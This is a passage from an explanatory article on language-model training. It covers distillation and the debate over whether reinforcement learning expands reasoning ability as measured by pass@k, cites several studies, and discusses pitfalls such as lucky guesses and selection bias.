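where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. An attempt that ends in a wrong answer still gives the student a correction at every token where the two models disagree, so distillation needs no grade for the outcome.

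The teacher must be competent at the task, or the student learns the teacher's mistakes. The two models must also divide text into the same tokens. Verma recommends training on tasks that the teacher solves and the student doesn't. Finding these tasks requires a grader, but only before training. In Verma's test on 200 GSM8K questions, the student gained one percentage point, which is within the margin of error. The gain was small because the student had little left to learn on GSM8K.

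### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If training only strengthens answers that a model already gives occasionally, it can never take the model beyond what it could do before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, before and after reinforcement learning.

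The trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model find correct answers more reliably but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation from a stronger model widened that range.

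An invented example with ten problems shows how the curves can cross. The original model has a 2% pass rate on each problem. After training, the pass rate is 90% on eight of them and 0.1% on the other two.

| Attempts per problem | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 72% |
| 16 | 28% | 80% |
| 256 | 99% | 85% |

The trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants an answer on the first attempt, but it has become worse at two problems the original model could sometimes solve.

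Verma found a smaller crossover with a 14-billion-parameter model on 30 problems. Training raised single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points, but the number of problems solved within 64 attempts fell from 20 to 19. The ten problems that the original model had never solved remained unsolved. Because of these results, Verma cancelled a planned longer run, but acknowledges that 30 problems is a small sample and that other training recipes might give different results.

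Supporters of prolonged training reply that most such experiments stop too early. NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 3,000 steps across five domains, periodically resetting the reference model, and reports sustained gains both on single attempts and in pass@k. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao et al., 2025) also attributes more diverse reasoning to prolonged training. According to *awesome RLVR boundary*, an online reading list, prolonged training expanded what models could do on letter-shaped puzzles that the original model handled poorly. The list also describes an experiment in which the reward stayed near zero for a long time, then rose abruptly after researchers changed the reward function partway through training.

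In the controlled graph-search experiment, the model had no successes on the hard version at first, but learned to solve it through reinforcement learning on easier versions alone. This is possible because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns on one can raise its odds of success on another. Mroueh's formula leaves out this effect. It treats each prompt on its own and has GRPO multiply the starting odds of success, so odds of zero stay at zero.

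The newest evidence is mixed. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) concludes that training mostly helps models finish their answers and give correct ones more reliably. For most of the recipes it compares, training changed the share of mathematics and physics problems within the model's reach by no more than about two percentage points.

A net change near zero can result from gains and losses that cancel out. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) measures the two separately. With 128 attempts per problem, the overall score fell during long training, mainly because the model could no longer solve some problems that it once could. When the model trained only on hard problems, its score rose steadily on problems the original model had failed. The overall decline that Yue and colleagues found is therefore compatible with the model learning to solve some new problems.

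In one image-generation study, the trained model solved more prompts overall than the original. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) gave both models up to 128 tries at each of 398 prompts. Both solved 362 and neither solved 13. The trained model alone solved 20, and the original alone solved 3, or 5 under stricter rules for judging the images. With 1,024 tries, the original also solved 10 of those 20. Most of the other ten specified unusual colours in a particular arrangement, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

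### What many attempts can and cannot show

A success in 1,024 attempts shows that the original model could already produce a correct answer, however rarely. On ten prompts, it failed to match the trained model's images after 1,024 tries each, but by the $3/n$ rule, its chance of success on each prompt could still be as high as 0.3%. As Yue and colleagues point out, a model that gives every token some probability will eventually write any answer, so pass@k is informative only for numbers of attempts that somebody could realistically make.

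Lucky guesses also count as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing uniformly at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 GSM8K questions that it answered correctly less than 5% of the time. On AIME 2024, it had one for five of the six questions they could judge. This is good evidence that most of the rare successes were real, but it covers few questions. The team's programming results are harder to explain by luck, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident.

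Length limits also distort the comparison. If the original model writes longer answers than the trained one, it may run out of tokens on problems it could otherwise solve. Qu and colleagues let every answer run to completion when they chose their hard problems, because cutting answers short makes easy problems look hard.

Choosing problems by their results exaggerates differences between models. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) picked eight problems that the original model and a standard trained model had each failed 16 times, but that a third model had solved at least once. The third model's accuracy on these problems was 9.4% in the 16 attempts used to choose them but 3.6% in a larger sample of 256, so the paper doesn't count them as evidence of new abilities. A similar caution applies to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), in which a self-play method solved close to 10%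 of 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning had never solved. Selecting these problems fixed the ordinary method's score at zero and left out any that only the ordinary method had solved. Still, the ordinary method had failed on them throughout a run of 4 million attempts, so a gain of more than 100 problems is hard to attribute to chance alone.

A high pass@k also helps only users who can recognise the successful attempt. With a mathematics answer key or a set of program tests, a user could run the original model 256 times and keep the answer that passes. Without such a check, one correct answer among 255 wrong ones is of little use, so training a model to succeed on the first attempt is valuable even if the original model could already produce every one of its answers.

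Nearly all of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and training runs far smaller than those at the leading laboratories. It is still unknown whether, in runs as large as the laboratories', gains on new problems accumulate or the model forgets old problems as quickly as it learns new ones.
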